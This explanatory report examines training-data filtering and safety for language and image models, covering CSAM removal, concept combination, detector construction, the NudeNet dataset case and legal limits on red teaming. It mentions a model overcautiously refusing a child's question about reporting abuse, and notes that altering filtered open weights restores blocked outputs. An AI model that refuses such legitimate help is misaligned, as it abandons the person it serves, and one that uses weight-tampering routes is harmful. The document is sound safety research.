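O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering training data works for knowledge but not for propensities, which are general tendencies such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in relatively few documents, so a model trained without those documents has little from which to work it out. An insult needs no special knowledge, and a model can put one together from ordinary words and from the arguments, novels and jokes that a filter leaves in the data.

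Medical text contains many words that seldom appear elsewhere, so a model trained without it can detect that they are unfamiliar. Toxic text mostly uses common words, and whether they are toxic depends on who says them to whom. "You people are all the same" could be an insult or a compliment to a team of reliable volunteers. A model needs examples of both uses to tell them apart.

This explanation fits the results better than a general rule that bad data makes good models or that filtering makes models safe, but it is still a hypothesis. The studies differ in model size, filtering method and tests, and none of them removed both toxic language and hazardous knowledge from otherwise identical models. But O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on the models of Maini and colleagues, and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist retraining better than the unfiltered ones.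 This supports their view that filtering for general harmfulness differs from filtering for facts.

### Whether descriptions can replace examples

A developer who cannot keep harmful examples can still keep text that describes that kind of material. For instance, the developer could train a model on a law against threats, a news report about a stalker and a guide for victims, without including any of the stalker's messages.

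Descriptions of harmful text often appear to be enough to teach a model to refuse. Maini and colleagues got more durable refusals from rewritten text, dialogues and moral lessons than from the original harmful pages. The evidence that descriptions teach a model to recognise harmful text is weaker. When Sam and colleagues used only rewritten text and refusals, starting earlier made safe and harmful text slightly easier to separate inside the model. The improvement was larger when they also used harmful passages with warning tags. A model therefore seems to learn something about harmful text from descriptions, but more when it also sees labelled examples.

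The difference probably matters most for indirect requests. A model that has only read descriptions of blackmail should be able to refuse when someone asks for a blackmail letter, but it may not recognise blackmail in a polite message that mentions a person's secret and then asks for a favour. Most of the refusal tests used plainly harmful requests, so they show little about how well such a model handles disguised ones.

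Probes can also overstate how well a model recognises harmful content, because researchers train them on labelled examples of the harmful category, even though the model itself may never have trained on any. A successful probe also doesn't mean that the model will act on the information the probe detects.

### What the results imply for illegal material

The amount removed matters as much as the kind. The experiments that changed recognition or refusal added or removed a substantial part of the training data, but the suspect links that LAION removed were a tiny share of its dataset. Removing so little is unlikely to affect a model's general understanding of abuse, whether the data are images or text. The duty to delete known illegal items therefore gives little reason to expect a less safe language model.

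Much broader filters could have that effect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filtering "not safe for work" content and sensitive personal details out of all the pretraining data for a language model. Such a filter can also remove lawful writing about abuse, which could teach a model what abuse is when it cannot learn from the abuse material itself.

Broad filtering may also reduce general ability. In experiments by Longpre and colleagues, the strictest toxicity filter lowered scores on question-answering tests by an average of 2.7%, though some of the drop may have come from having less data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that large models with enough training did best with no quality filter at all. That study was about junk text, not safety, but it weakens the argument that a developer loses nothing by deleting doubtful pages.

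Each kind of unlawful data resembles a different stand-in:

- **Personal data** are precise facts, like the biology in *Deep Ignorance*. Deleting one person's phone number can keep a model from memorising it, and the model can still learn from other text what a phone number looks like and when to withhold one.
- **Infringing copies** are also specific. A model that never trained on a novel or on quotations from it can't recite it. It also can't recognise a long passage from it, so the developer still needs an output filter.
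- **Abusive text** is probably closer to toxic language. Writing it takes no rare knowledge, and a capable model may be able to compose it from what it learned in lawful text. Removing examples is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent it.

For abusive text, the most promising approach is to delete the illegal items and keep lawful writing about abuse. The developer can then add explanations and refusal dialogues that people write without using the illegal material. Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite lawful pages, but doing this with illegal text would be risky because the developer would first have to hold and process it.

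Developers should test a filtered model on requests it should answer as well as requests it should refuse. A model that refuses both a request for abusive text and a child's question about how to report abuse has learned to avoid the subject of abuse without learning to recognise harmful requests.

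## How removal changes what an image generator can produce

An image generator can produce new abuse images even if its training data contained none, because it can combine subjects it learned from separate pictures. Deleting known illegal files keeps a model from copying them, but to keep it from making new abuse images, a developer would also have to remove either the pictures of children or the adult sexual content. Most of that material is lawful, and no filter finds all of it.

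### How image models combine subjects

Generators such as Stable Diffusion learn from pictures with captions. The training program adds random noise to a picture, and the model learns to remove the noise using the caption as a guide. Over millions of examples, it learns what each word contributes to a picture. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes it using the user's text as the guide. A model trained on pictures of giraffes and of people in raincoats can therefore draw a giraffe in a raincoat, even if its training data included no such picture.

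Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) measured how much unsafe output this ability can account for in *No Safe Dose*. They trained the same image model on versions of a dataset of about eight million pictures, varying the share of pictures that a classifier had flagged for nudity, violence, weapons and similar content. Each model produced 10,000 images, 90% of them from prompts meant to draw out unsafe content.

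| Flagged share of training images | Unsafe share of output |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Filtering helped, but a model trained on no flagged images still produced unsafe ones about a sixth of the time. Unsafe images that the classifier missed account for little of this. When the researchers kept only images that four different classifiers had all passed, the rate fell to 13.6%. Most of the training images were generated by other AI models, and the rate rose to 23.1% when the researchers used filtered web images instead. They attribute most of the remaining unsafe output to the model's ability to combine individually safe images into unsafe ones. On ordinary prompts, every model's unsafe rate was about 1%.

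The text encoder, which turns the user's words into numbers, also affects what the generator produces. Developers usually take it ready-made from another model, so filtering the generator's training pictures doesn't change what the encoder learned elsewhere. With an encoder designed to suppress unsafe concepts, the rate for the fully filtered dataset fell from 16.6% to 9.6%.

Later training can undo some of the benefit of filtering. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their cleanest model on a small set of attractive pictures, all safe, and its unsafe rate rose to 25.3%. A developer who filters the pretraining data therefore has to retest the model after every later training stage.

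### The advice to keep children and sexual content apart

Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), written with the organisation All Tech Is Human and several companies, addresses this problem by advising developers of open-source models to make "best efforts" to avoid training on both depictions of children and adult sexual content. The advice covers images, video and audio. It adds that models built to make people look younger should not be trained on any adult sexual content.

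Ten companies made the first commitments in April 2024. *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (Polgar, 2024) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke, which runs an image-generation platform, joined later.

The companies made different commitments. The general principle commits a company to "addressing the risk" of having both kinds of content in its training data, but lets it choose how. Only some companies also adopted more detailed measures, one of which is to separate the two kinds of content. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* includes that measure.

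Portnoff and Simpson (2025), in *Safety by Design*, collected the companies' own accounts of their first year, which Thorn did not audit.

| Company | What it reported about its training data |
|---|---|
| Metaphysic | It separates sexual content from depictions of children |
| Mistral AI | It removes all nudity, but offers no image generator of its own |
| Anthropic | It has begun to filter adult content from crawled images, but released no image generator |
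| Google, Meta, OpenAI | They filter out CSAM; none describes separating the two subjects |
| Civitai, Invoke | They train no models of their own |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Stability AI | They referred to their own transparency reports |

Only Metaphysic describes doing what the advice asks. Its task is unusually easy because it makes video effects from footage that film studios supply, and its staff look at every item. Even so, it reports around 95% accuracy in detecting sexual content and generally worse results in estimating age.

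The advice on separation is aimed at open models, but the collected accounts give no detail on how Stability AI, the signatory best known for open image generators, follows it. Companies that don't mention separation may still practise it. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) concludes that removing CSAM "isn't enough" and that more companies need measures against combination. It also warns that ordinary adult-content filters can miss CSAM, so developers who remove nudity still need to check images against hash lists.

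### What a 94% filter leaves behind

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) ran the main test of the advice in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They removed pictures of children because "a person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". These included drawings and pictures that show only part of a child, since a model can learn from those too.

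A comparison of more than 20 ways to find pictures of children included software that estimates age from faces, models that answer questions about an image, and searches of the captions. On a test set of about 10,000 captioned pictures, the best method using captions alone found 58.8% of the pictures of children, the best using images alone found 87.9%, and a combination of the two found 93.9%.

Suppose that 50 million images in a dataset show children. A filter that finds 94% of them removes 47 million and leaves 3 million.

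The filter also removes many pictures that show no child. When Creţu and colleagues applied their best method to CC3M, a dataset of 2.3 million captioned pictures, it deleted 27.2% of the pictures, although only about 7% showed children. If the share of pictures showing children were the same, a dataset with 50 million such pictures would hold about 714 million in total.

| | Shows a child | Shows no child |
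|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 50 million | 664 million |
| Removed | 47 million | 147 million |
| Left | 3 million | 517 million |

Three million pictures are far more than a model needs to learn to draw children. About 9,800 pictures of children remained in the filtered CC3M, and the model trained on it could still draw children. To leave that few out of 50 million such pictures, a filter would have to find 99.98% of them.

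The share of such pictures may matter more than their number. Friedrich and colleagues found that the same 96,000 unsafe images had a larger effect in a dataset of one million than in one of eight million. Even if share matters more, the filter in this example would still be inadequate, because the remaining pictures of children would make up about 0.6% of the cleaned dataset, the same share as in the filtered CC3M.

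### What the filtered models could still draw

Creţu and colleagues trained image models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two datasets, CC3M and LAION-Face, keeping everything else the same. LAION-Face contains 34.3 million pictures with faces. Testing with abuse images would have been illegal, so they used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in. They chose glasses partly because glasses can change whether a viewer sees the person as a child. Paid raters judged whether each image showed a child wearing glasses and how old the child looked.

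For closed models, which users can reach only through a company's service, the filter gave limited protection. The filtered models produced the stand-in less often, but 12 attempts at most were enough for a 95% chance of getting it. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If a user needs 12 attempts, r is a little over 22%. A filter that cut r to 1% would raise that to 299 attempts for the same chance.

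Filtering did not protect open-weight models. Once the researchers altered the filtered models' weights, the models produced the stand-in almost as readily as the unfiltered ones. Filtering also did not significantly affect whether an altered model could depict a particular child.

A perfect detector would not solve this. The researchers imitated perfect filtering by testing an existing model on a cartoon character that first appeared after the model was trained. The model could not draw the character at first, but after they altered its weights, it could draw the character and even add glasses. The biology filters tested on language models held up much better against retraining, perhaps because a model can learn one character's appearance faster than a body of scientific facts.

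The filter did make the children look older. Raters put their average age at about seven and a half in images from the unfiltered models and about 15 in images from the filtered ones. Altering the weights brought the average back down to 10 or 11. The older appearance would not make an abuse image lawful, since the US definition covers anyone under 18.

### Effects on playgrounds, mothers and women

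Removing pictures of children also removes whatever else tends to appear in them. After filtering, the model trained on LAION-Face was worse at drawing playgrounds. Every picture in that dataset contains a face, so most of its playgrounds probably had children in them. The model trained on CC3M did not get worse at this, probably because more than half of CC3M's pictures contain no people and enough empty playgrounds remained.

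Both filtered models produced images of mothers who looked older. The LAION-Face model also rendered women and mothers more often as paintings or other stylised images. A more precise filter fixed some of these problems but created others. For example, the CC3M model produced fewer recognisable playgrounds.

These changes barely affected a standard measure of overall image quality. A developer who checks only that measure could release a model without noticing that it has become worse at ordinary subjects connected with children.

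### Objections to the study

Filtering still raises the effort needed, and it does not have to work alone. A company that runs a closed model can also check requests and outputs, so each extra attempt is another chance to catch the user. Creţu and colleagues tested only filtering and call for research on combining it with other safeguards. They also caution that people who seek abuse images are highly motivated, so a small obstacle may not deter them.

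The use of glasses as a stand-in for abuse images is a more serious limitation. Glasses are simpler and more common, so a filtered model might be worse at producing the real combination, and the study could overstate how easily filtering fails. It could also understate this, because its models were small and those trained on billions of pictures usually combine subjects better. The result for open models depends less on the stand-in, since the cartoon character test showed that someone can add a subject that wasn't in the model's training data.

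In *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues list as open problems how partial cleaning affects a model and how to prevent unwanted combinations. They point to research suggesting that a model needs a critical number of examples before it can combine two subjects. If so, a much better filter might protect closed models, but nobody knows what that number is for abuse images.

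### Removing the sexual content instead

Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022, and kept images of children. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes the company's founder, Emad Mostaque: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." (NSFW, "not safe for work", mostly means sexual content here.) According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the company trained the model from scratch on part of LAION-5B, the dataset in which researchers later found abuse images. It filtered the data with a classifier that scores how likely a picture is to be unsafe, using a strict threshold of 0.1.

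Some users protested about the limits on nudity, and also because the new version was worse at imitating named artists and depicting celebrities. Fortune (2022) attributes the problems with artists and celebrities to a change in how the tool encodes data, not to the filter. A few weeks later the company released version 2.1, and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) advertised "less restrictive dataset filtering". A model card on Hugging Face shows that the threshold rose to 0.98 for the final training, so the filter excluded only pictures that the classifier scored as almost certainly unsafe.

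Creţu and colleagues note that researchers later found the version 2 models could still generate sexually explicit images. This is weak evidence against strict filtering, because the version 2 family includes 2.1, which used a looser filter. The older version 1 models, trained without this filter, also stayed in circulation, and Creţu and colleagues describe them as popular with people who make abuse images.

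Sexual content is also hard to define. A developer has to decide what to do with nude paintings, medical photographs and pictures of breastfeeding. Thorn notes that what counts as pornographic depends heavily on context, and that careless judgments can worsen discrimination against marginalised groups.

For a general-purpose image generator, removing sexual content still looks like a better choice than removing images of children, because the model probably loses fewer everyday subjects. In the experiments by Friedrich and colleagues, filtering also had the most effect on nudity and sexual content, and hardly any on hate and self-harm. The developers of an earlier model, GLIDE, went further and removed all pictures of people. They could not get the filtered model to draw people, but few users would want a generator with that limitation.

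### Training on unwanted content and then detaching it

Filtering can also reduce image quality. *Pristine Models* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes training on the unwanted content but confining it to a removable branch of the network. A language model splits each caption in two. The name of the unwanted subject goes to the removable branch, and the rest, such as lighting, pose and background, goes to a shared branch. The developer detaches the removable branch after training.

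The test used ImageNet, a collection of pictures in 1,000 categories, with dogs and their relatives treated as safe and everything else as unsafe. The figures below are for one of the two model designs tested, and show how often a classifier recognised the requested subject in the output.

| Model | Safe subjects | "Unsafe" subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 83% | 56% |
| Trained on safe pictures only | 79% | 0% |
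| Unsafe branch detached | 91% | 0% |

Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality from filtering, but they removed at most about 15% of their pictures. The ImageNet filter removed 869 of the 1,000 categories. A detachable branch is therefore likely to help most when the unwanted content is a large part of the data.

No developer could lawfully use this method on CSAM, because it requires training on the unwanted pictures. It might suit adult sexual content, but the experiment with the cartoon character suggests that anyone with the weights could teach the model the missing subject again.

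### What a duty to delete known files can achieve

Deleting known abuse images from the training data prevents a model from copying them and removes one source from which it can learn to produce such material. Deletion is unlikely to change much else, because the known files are a tiny share of a web-scale dataset, and the experiments that changed what image models produce altered far more of the data. A developer can fully comply with the duty to remove these images and still release a model that can produce new abuse images.

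The evidence is too weak to justify extending the duty to lawful pictures of children. With current detectors, that would mean scanning every picture in a dataset and deleting about three pictures without a child for each one with a child. It would also give open-weight models no lasting protection. A duty like Australia's, to reduce the risk that a model produces abuse material, fits the problem better because it also covers models trained only on lawful pictures. The developer can then choose which content to leave out and which other safeguards to add. For an open-weight model, it has to make those choices before release, while it can still withhold the weights.

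## Building detectors without keeping the material

A developer's main model does not have to recognise abuse images if a separate detector does. Hash lists catch only known files, so the detector also needs a classifier. Classifiers normally learn from examples that the developer may not hold.

New images may make up a large part of the problem. According to Thorn's *Safer impact report 2026* (2026), the scanning tool that Thorn sells to online platforms matched nearly 1.5 million files to known CSAM in 2025 and flagged more than 3.84 million as possible new CSAM. The second figure counts predictions, so it probably includes some lawful files.

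A detector can also protect a model that is already in use. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) reports that some users upload abuse images to ChatGPT and ask it to describe them in detail. The company checks uploads with hash matching and Thorn's classifier, so it can block such a request even if ChatGPT would not recognise the image.

### Who may hold examples

Kale and colleagues set out what different groups may do with the material, mainly under US law.

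| Group | Hold the material | Use hash lists | Train a detector on the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No |
| AI developers and platforms | Only in limited cases | Yes | Only in limited cases |
| Reporting hotlines, such as NCMEC and the IWF | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Law enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most developers therefore have to work through a hotline or a police force. The police may train detectors themselves, but Kale and colleagues note that police forces may lack the money or technical expertise.

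Thorn is one organisation that works this way. According to Thorn's *Introducing Safer Predict* (2025), partners including NCMEC supply the confirmed CSAM that Thorn uses to train its image and video classifiers. Developers can buy these classifiers instead of building their own, and Thorn's *Protect your AI model from misuse* advertises them for scanning training data as well as users' uploads.

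### Sending the code to the data

A developer can train a detector on images it never sees by sending its code to whoever holds them. Rolan, Dalins and Wilson (2022), in *The Data Airlock*, describe a system that Monash University in Melbourne built with Australia's federal police. It works like this:

1. Police staff load the images into encrypted storage on site, with labels from past criminal investigations.
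2. A researcher uploads the code for a model through a website.
3. Police staff read the code, looking for anything that could carry images out, and sign it digitally so that nobody can change it unnoticed.
4. A secure server checks the signature, opens temporary access to the images and runs the code in isolation. The researcher cannot interact with the job while it runs.
5. The server closes the access. Police staff inspect the results for traces of the images before releasing them.

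Rolan and colleagues judged the system a success because outside researchers could develop and improve classifiers without viewing the material. But police staff had to vet everything by hand, and the server ran only one job at a time. Errors in the images or labels were also hard to detect because the researchers could not look at either. If a classifier kept missing one group of pictures, an engineer would normally open them and might notice that they were all badly lit. With this system, the engineer would have to ask police staff to look at them.

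Working through partners also takes time. Waiting for their feedback "limits the velocity at which we can do some of this work", Thorn's David Rust-Smith told Mithani. A detector that needs 20 rounds of changes would take four weeks at one round per working day, but nearly five months if each round took a week because a partner had to run the test.

The trained model also poses a risk, because someone may be able to reconstruct training images from its weights. The Australian system protected the data but not the models. That was acceptable because only the police would use the classifiers, and the police trusted the researchers not to pass them on. A company that wanted to sell its classifier would need a stricter check, because nobody can find a memorised image by reading the weights.

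Evaluating a finished detector is easier, because only the scores have to leave the secure site. The developer can measure false alarms on lawful pictures and ask an authorised holder to measure how much abuse material the detector catches. For example, the developer sets the threshold so that the detector flags one lawful picture in 10,000. The holder then runs it on 2,000 confirmed abuse images not used in its training and reports that it caught 1,700, or 85%. The margin of error for a random sample of that size is about 1.6 percentage points.

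### Combining an age estimator with a nudity detector

Another approach avoids training on abuse images by splitting the task in two. *Detecting sexually explicit content* (Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut, 2024) proposes a system in which one model estimates age and another detects sexually explicit content. The system flags a picture as CSAM if it appears both to show a child and to be sexually explicit. In principle, a developer can train both models on lawful pictures.

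The combination can appear in images that do not show abuse, especially if the second model detects only nudity. A photograph of a mother breastfeeding, for example, shows a child and a bare breast. Gutfeter and colleagues warn that sexual posing can be hard to distinguish from neutral nudity, and that an erotic picture may show no nudity. A simple nudity detector would therefore flag some family photographs and miss some abuse images.

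Together, the two models also miss any picture that either one misses. In the 2025 tests by Creţu and colleagues, the best image-only method found 87.9% of pictures of children. Suppose the other model finds 95% of sexual content, close to the accuracy the company Metaphysic reports for its own detector. If their errors are independent, the pair catches 0.879 × 0.95, or about 84%, of pictures that have both features.

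The result on real abuse images could be worse. Thorn criticises tools that combine age recognition with adult pornography, which it says "differs drastically from CSAM content". Thorn sells a competing product, but the objection is plausible because classifiers generally do worse on images unlike their training examples.

### Training on lawful neighbouring material

Training an age estimator requires pictures of children, and collecting them from the web raises its own privacy problems. Monash University's *Crowdsourcing to combat child abuse* describes a campaign called My Pictures Matter, in which adults donate photographs of themselves as children. The donors consent to this use and can see what the researchers do with the pictures. Researchers can use these photographs to train a model to recognize children, but not to recognize abuse.

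Researchers also use adult nudity as a stand-in for abuse images. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open problem whether results on such stand-ins hold for real material. A detector that does well on the stand-in could fail on abuse images, and its developer could not lawfully test for this alone. Mai and colleagues want authorised organisations to repeat these experiments on real material, which would also show which stand-ins are reliable.

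### Text and file metadata

Some detectors use only a file's metadata, which is information about the file rather than its visual content. *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2020) proposes one such classifier. In the paper's own tests, it wrongly flagged 0.5% of lawful files from sources unlike its training data. That rate might be acceptable for sorting files on a suspect's computer, where abuse images may be common, but it would produce about 29 million false alarms in a dataset the size of LAION-5B.

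Metadata is also only indirect evidence. An illegal picture can have an innocent description, and a crawler may save little more than a caption and a web address.

Text classifiers look for conversations about abuse. Thorn trains its own on real messages, including requests for abuse material and discussions of blackmail over intimate images. It also markets a text classifier for finding passages in training data that could make a model misbehave. A classifier trained on private messages may do worse on web pages, where survivors and teachers discuss the same subjects.

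Text is easier to check than images in the United States because, according to Mai and colleagues, federal CSAM law covers images specifically. The law may differ elsewhere. Rolan and colleagues quote the Australian definition, which includes material that "describes" child sexual abuse.

### Storing numbers instead of pictures

An image model can turn a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. Similar pictures have similar embeddings, so a developer can train a classifier on the embeddings and delete the pictures. Kale and colleagues report that companies may be allowed to do this in some cases with CSAM they detect on their own platforms.

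The legal risk of storing embeddings depends on whether anyone can turn those numbers back into a picture. Mai and colleagues quote US Justice Department guidance that "data that can be converted into a visual image" counts as CSAM. An embedding leaves out much of an image's detail, but how much depends on the model that made it. Before storing embeddings, a developer should get legal advice and test with lawful pictures how much of an image someone could reconstruct.

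Deleting the pictures also makes the detector harder to improve. If a better image model comes out, the developer cannot compute new embeddings for the old examples, and nobody can recheck an example to correct its label.

*FALCON* (2020) describes how several organisations can train a classifier together without any of them seeing the pictures. Software splits each picture into parts that look like random numbers and gives each organisation only some of them. For a pixel with a brightness of 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, the software could pick 200 and 90 at random and use 86 as the third part. The three numbers add up to 376, and subtracting 256 gives 120. No single number reveals the brightness, but the organisations can still train the classifier by calculating with the parts.

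Splitting pictures into parts held by different organisations protects them only as long as the organisations do not collude. Combining the parts can recreate a picture, so under the US guidance they might still count as CSAM. Somebody must also lawfully hold the original to split it.

### Giving a general model a written policy

A developer can also give a general model a written definition of what to look for. *SafeVision* (2025) describes an image filter that works this way. Its definition of sexual content includes nudity without an educational or artistic context, so the filter can in principle make exceptions that a simple nudity detector cannot.

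The definition of crime is much less useful for finding abuse images. It includes child pornography only as one item in a list of illegal activities, alongside graffiti and credit card fraud. A developer therefore cannot tell from a "crime" flag whether to report a picture or merely leave it out of the dataset.

A separate, more detailed definition would help, but the model would still depend on what it had learned elsewhere. Experiments with harmful text suggest that models learn more from descriptions with labelled examples than from descriptions alone. A developer also needs an authorised holder of real material to test how well a written policy works on it. OpenAI uses its own models to detect possible abuse, but combines them with Thorn's classifier, hash matching and expert review of what the classifiers flag.

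### Abuse images in the NudeNet dataset

Even a dataset made for building detectors can contain abuse images. NudeNet, which researchers use to train nudity detectors, is a collection of more than 700,000 pictures from social media, image hosts and adult websites. Starting in June 2019, anyone could download it from Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site.

In 2025 Mark Russo, an independent app developer, used the NudeNet dataset to test a nudity detector he was building. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that he unpacked the dataset in his Google Drive, and Google suspended his account soon afterwards. On 31 July he lost 14 years of email and the services his apps depended on. He explained that the images came from a research dataset, but Google rejected two appeals.

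Russo also alerted NCMEC and C3P, and C3P searched the dataset using image matching and manual review. *Canadian Centre for Child Protection's Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that C3P found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected were abusive or otherwise harmful material showing minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims. C3P did not search for abuse material it had not seen before, so the dataset may have contained more.

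C3P sent Academic Torrents a removal notice, and the site took the dataset down. Google suspended Russo's account and restored it months later, when 404 Media asked about the case. The company said its review should have found that the upload was "non-malicious".

By then NudeNet had been in use for years. C3P found more than 250 academic works that cited or used the dataset, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 works it examined, 13 had used the dataset and 29 had used the classifier.

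About one in 1,000 NudeNet images was suspect, compared with one in 1.8 million in the Stanford study of LAION-5B. The searches used different methods, but a large difference is unsurprising because NudeNet focuses on nudity. Anyone collecting sexual images to train a detector has more reason to check them against hash lists than someone building a general dataset. An independent developer like Russo may not have access to those lists, so the check should happen before publication.

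The removal notice stopped downloads from one site, but it did not delete researchers' copies or change the classifiers already trained on them. In C3P's sample, more than twice as many projects had used the classifier as had used the dataset. Retraining the classifier without the suspect images would probably barely change its accuracy, since they make up only about 0.1% of the data. It would also cost far less than retraining a large generative model.

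Russo's experience could discourage others from reporting what they find. Google's scanner detected a problem that had gone unreported through six years of research use, but Russo, who then reported it to child-protection organisations, lost his account. The US reporting duty does not require a provider to reject a user's credible explanation.

C3P recommends that distributors check datasets with organisations that can verify suspect images, and give users a way to report such images. It also wants research ethics boards to ask where a project's data came from. Boards should also ask where the training data for ready-made classifiers came from, or they would miss most of the use that C3P found.

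### Whether more researchers should have access

The case for wider access is that it could lead to better detectors. Kale and colleagues argue that accurate classifiers require data from real offenders, and that even organisations with access to CSAM have no public benchmark for testing their tools. Independent tests matter more when a law might require platforms to use these tools. Solomon's *Europol AI* reports that Thorn has lobbied in Brussels since 2022 for a proposal that would require messaging platforms to use classifiers like its own.

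The people in the images have a strong interest in nobody making further copies. A copy on a university server could leak, and someone could pose as a researcher to get one. Viewing the material can also traumatise researchers. Kale and colleagues call the existing restrictions "ethical and necessary", even though they want vetted institutions to have secure, limited ways to evaluate AI systems.

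Most research on detectors does not require a new copy of the material. Kale and colleagues note that hotlines can already give other institutions secure, limited access for building detection tools. Funding more staff to prepare data, vet code and run tests could therefore help many researchers without a broad new exemption from the possession laws. A hotline could also keep a private set of test images, run competing detectors on it and publish the results. Vendors would have to trust the hotline with their models, and the Australian system was not designed to protect vendors' models.

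Some researchers may still need to see why a detector fails. Analysts who already view the material could describe the errors, or a researcher could work temporarily at the hotline or police force. Either would be slower than giving universities their own copies, but would not expose victims to the risk of another leak.

Victims may object even if the holder releases no new copy, because images of them would still help build someone else's product. Kale and colleagues advise AI companies to consult survivors about incomplete data cleaning and the harm of being victimised again. Hotlines should also consult survivors before letting companies train detectors on images of them.

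## Testing safeguards when the test output would be illegal

A developer can test a detector on existing abuse images with the help of someone who lawfully holds them. Testing an image generator is harder because the test can create new ones. Developers usually check a model's safeguards by red teaming, which means trying to make the model produce what it should not. If a tester tries to make a model produce abuse images and the safeguards fail, the tester may have committed a crime.

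Testing a model is legally risky even if it generates nothing illegal. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues write in *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) that attempting to generate CSAM is unlawful in the United States, whatever the tester's intent and whether or not the attempt works. This may overstate the law, since a criminal attempt normally requires an intention to commit the crime, and a tester hopes that the model will refuse. Even so, few companies would want to risk prosecution.

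OpenAI says such testing is illegal in the United States. Kale and colleagues report that some developers test harmless stand-ins instead and others avoid such tests entirely. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mithani that in-house experts red team for child sexual exploitation material, but the company did not explain how. Meta, Microsoft and others have promised to follow Thorn's safety principles, which include red teaming for AI-generated CSAM, a kind of test that they cannot safely carry out in full under US law.

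According to Kale and colleagues, only law enforcement may generate abuse material. Hotlines such as NCMEC may hold existing abuse images but may not create new ones, so a developer cannot rely on the organisation that helps test its detectors to test its image generator too.

### When an AI-generated image is illegal

In 2002 the US Supreme Court held in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* that the Constitution protects wholly synthetic images of children unless they are obscene or show a real, identifiable child. Congress responded in 2003 by enacting section 1466A of Title 18, which makes it a crime to produce, distribute or possess an obscene image of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, even if no such child exists. Hall and Carpenter (2026), whose client was convicted over a cartoon, quote the section in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* as covering "a visual depiction of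 any kind", including drawings and cartoons.

US courts treat an image as obscene if it meets all three parts of a test from 1973:

- The average person, applying community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex.
- It shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way.
- It lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

A tester would have only a weak argument that an image made to check a safeguard has scientific value, because the legal test concerns the value of the work itself, and the image would be the same if an offender had made it. The tester also would not find out whether a jury agreed until after being prosecuted.

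Mai and colleagues compare US federal law with the law of England and Wales.

| | England and Wales | US federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Making an AI-generated abuse image of a child | Crime | Crime if the image is obscene, shows an identifiable child or is indistinguishable from one of a real child |
| Possessing one | Crime | Crime under the same conditions, with a limited exception for private possession at home |
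| Making a fake intimate image of an adult without consent | Crime | Not a federal crime, although publishing it is |
| Exemption for testers | Enacted but not yet usable | None |

The 2002 ruling leaves the US ban on "indistinguishable" images open to challenge when the images are neither obscene nor based on a real child. English law mainly distinguishes images by how realistic they look. It treats a photorealistic fake as equivalent to an indecent photograph, and covers cartoons and other unrealistic images under a separate offence with a different threshold.

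### Why the Anderegg ruling does not protect testers

The limited exception for private possession comes from *United States v. Anderegg*, which the Seventh Circuit decided on 25 August 2026. Prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg used Stable Diffusion to make realistic abuse images and sent some to a minor on Instagram. They charged him under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and with transferring them to a child under 16.

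A trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the appeals court agreed. It relied on the Supreme Court's decision in *Stanley v. Georgia*, which held in 1969 that people have a right to possess obscene material in their own homes. In 1990 the Supreme Court allowed states to ban home possession of abuse images of real children, but the government conceded that Anderegg's images showed no real child.

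This helps a company's testers very little, because the right depends on the privacy of the home, and a company's servers are not a home. Letting testers work from home would not help either, because the ruling covers only possession. Making an image may still count as illegal production, and sending it to a colleague may count as illegal distribution. The production and distribution charges against Anderegg still stand. The Justice Department (2026) also announced that, after a trial in June, a jury had convicted a man of using AI to produce obscene images.

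A tester also cannot know in advance whether an output will show a real child. The model may reproduce a memorised photograph of one or generate a recognisable likeness. The ruling would not protect possession of either image, even at home.

The decision may not last. The Seventh Circuit wrote that it had "some concerns" about the lines the Supreme Court had drawn but could not change them. One judge added that courts would benefit from new guidance, according to *7th Circuit* (2026), by the legal news service Mealey's. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI*, also calls on the Supreme Court to clarify the law. For now, the ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and decides only how the statute applies to Anderegg's case.

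### The UK's technology testing defence

The UK has chosen to authorise particular testers. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* provides for a "technology testing defence", which the government added to the bill in November 2025. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025) explains that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when testing whether AI could produce abuse images. As a result, developers could not tell when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked.

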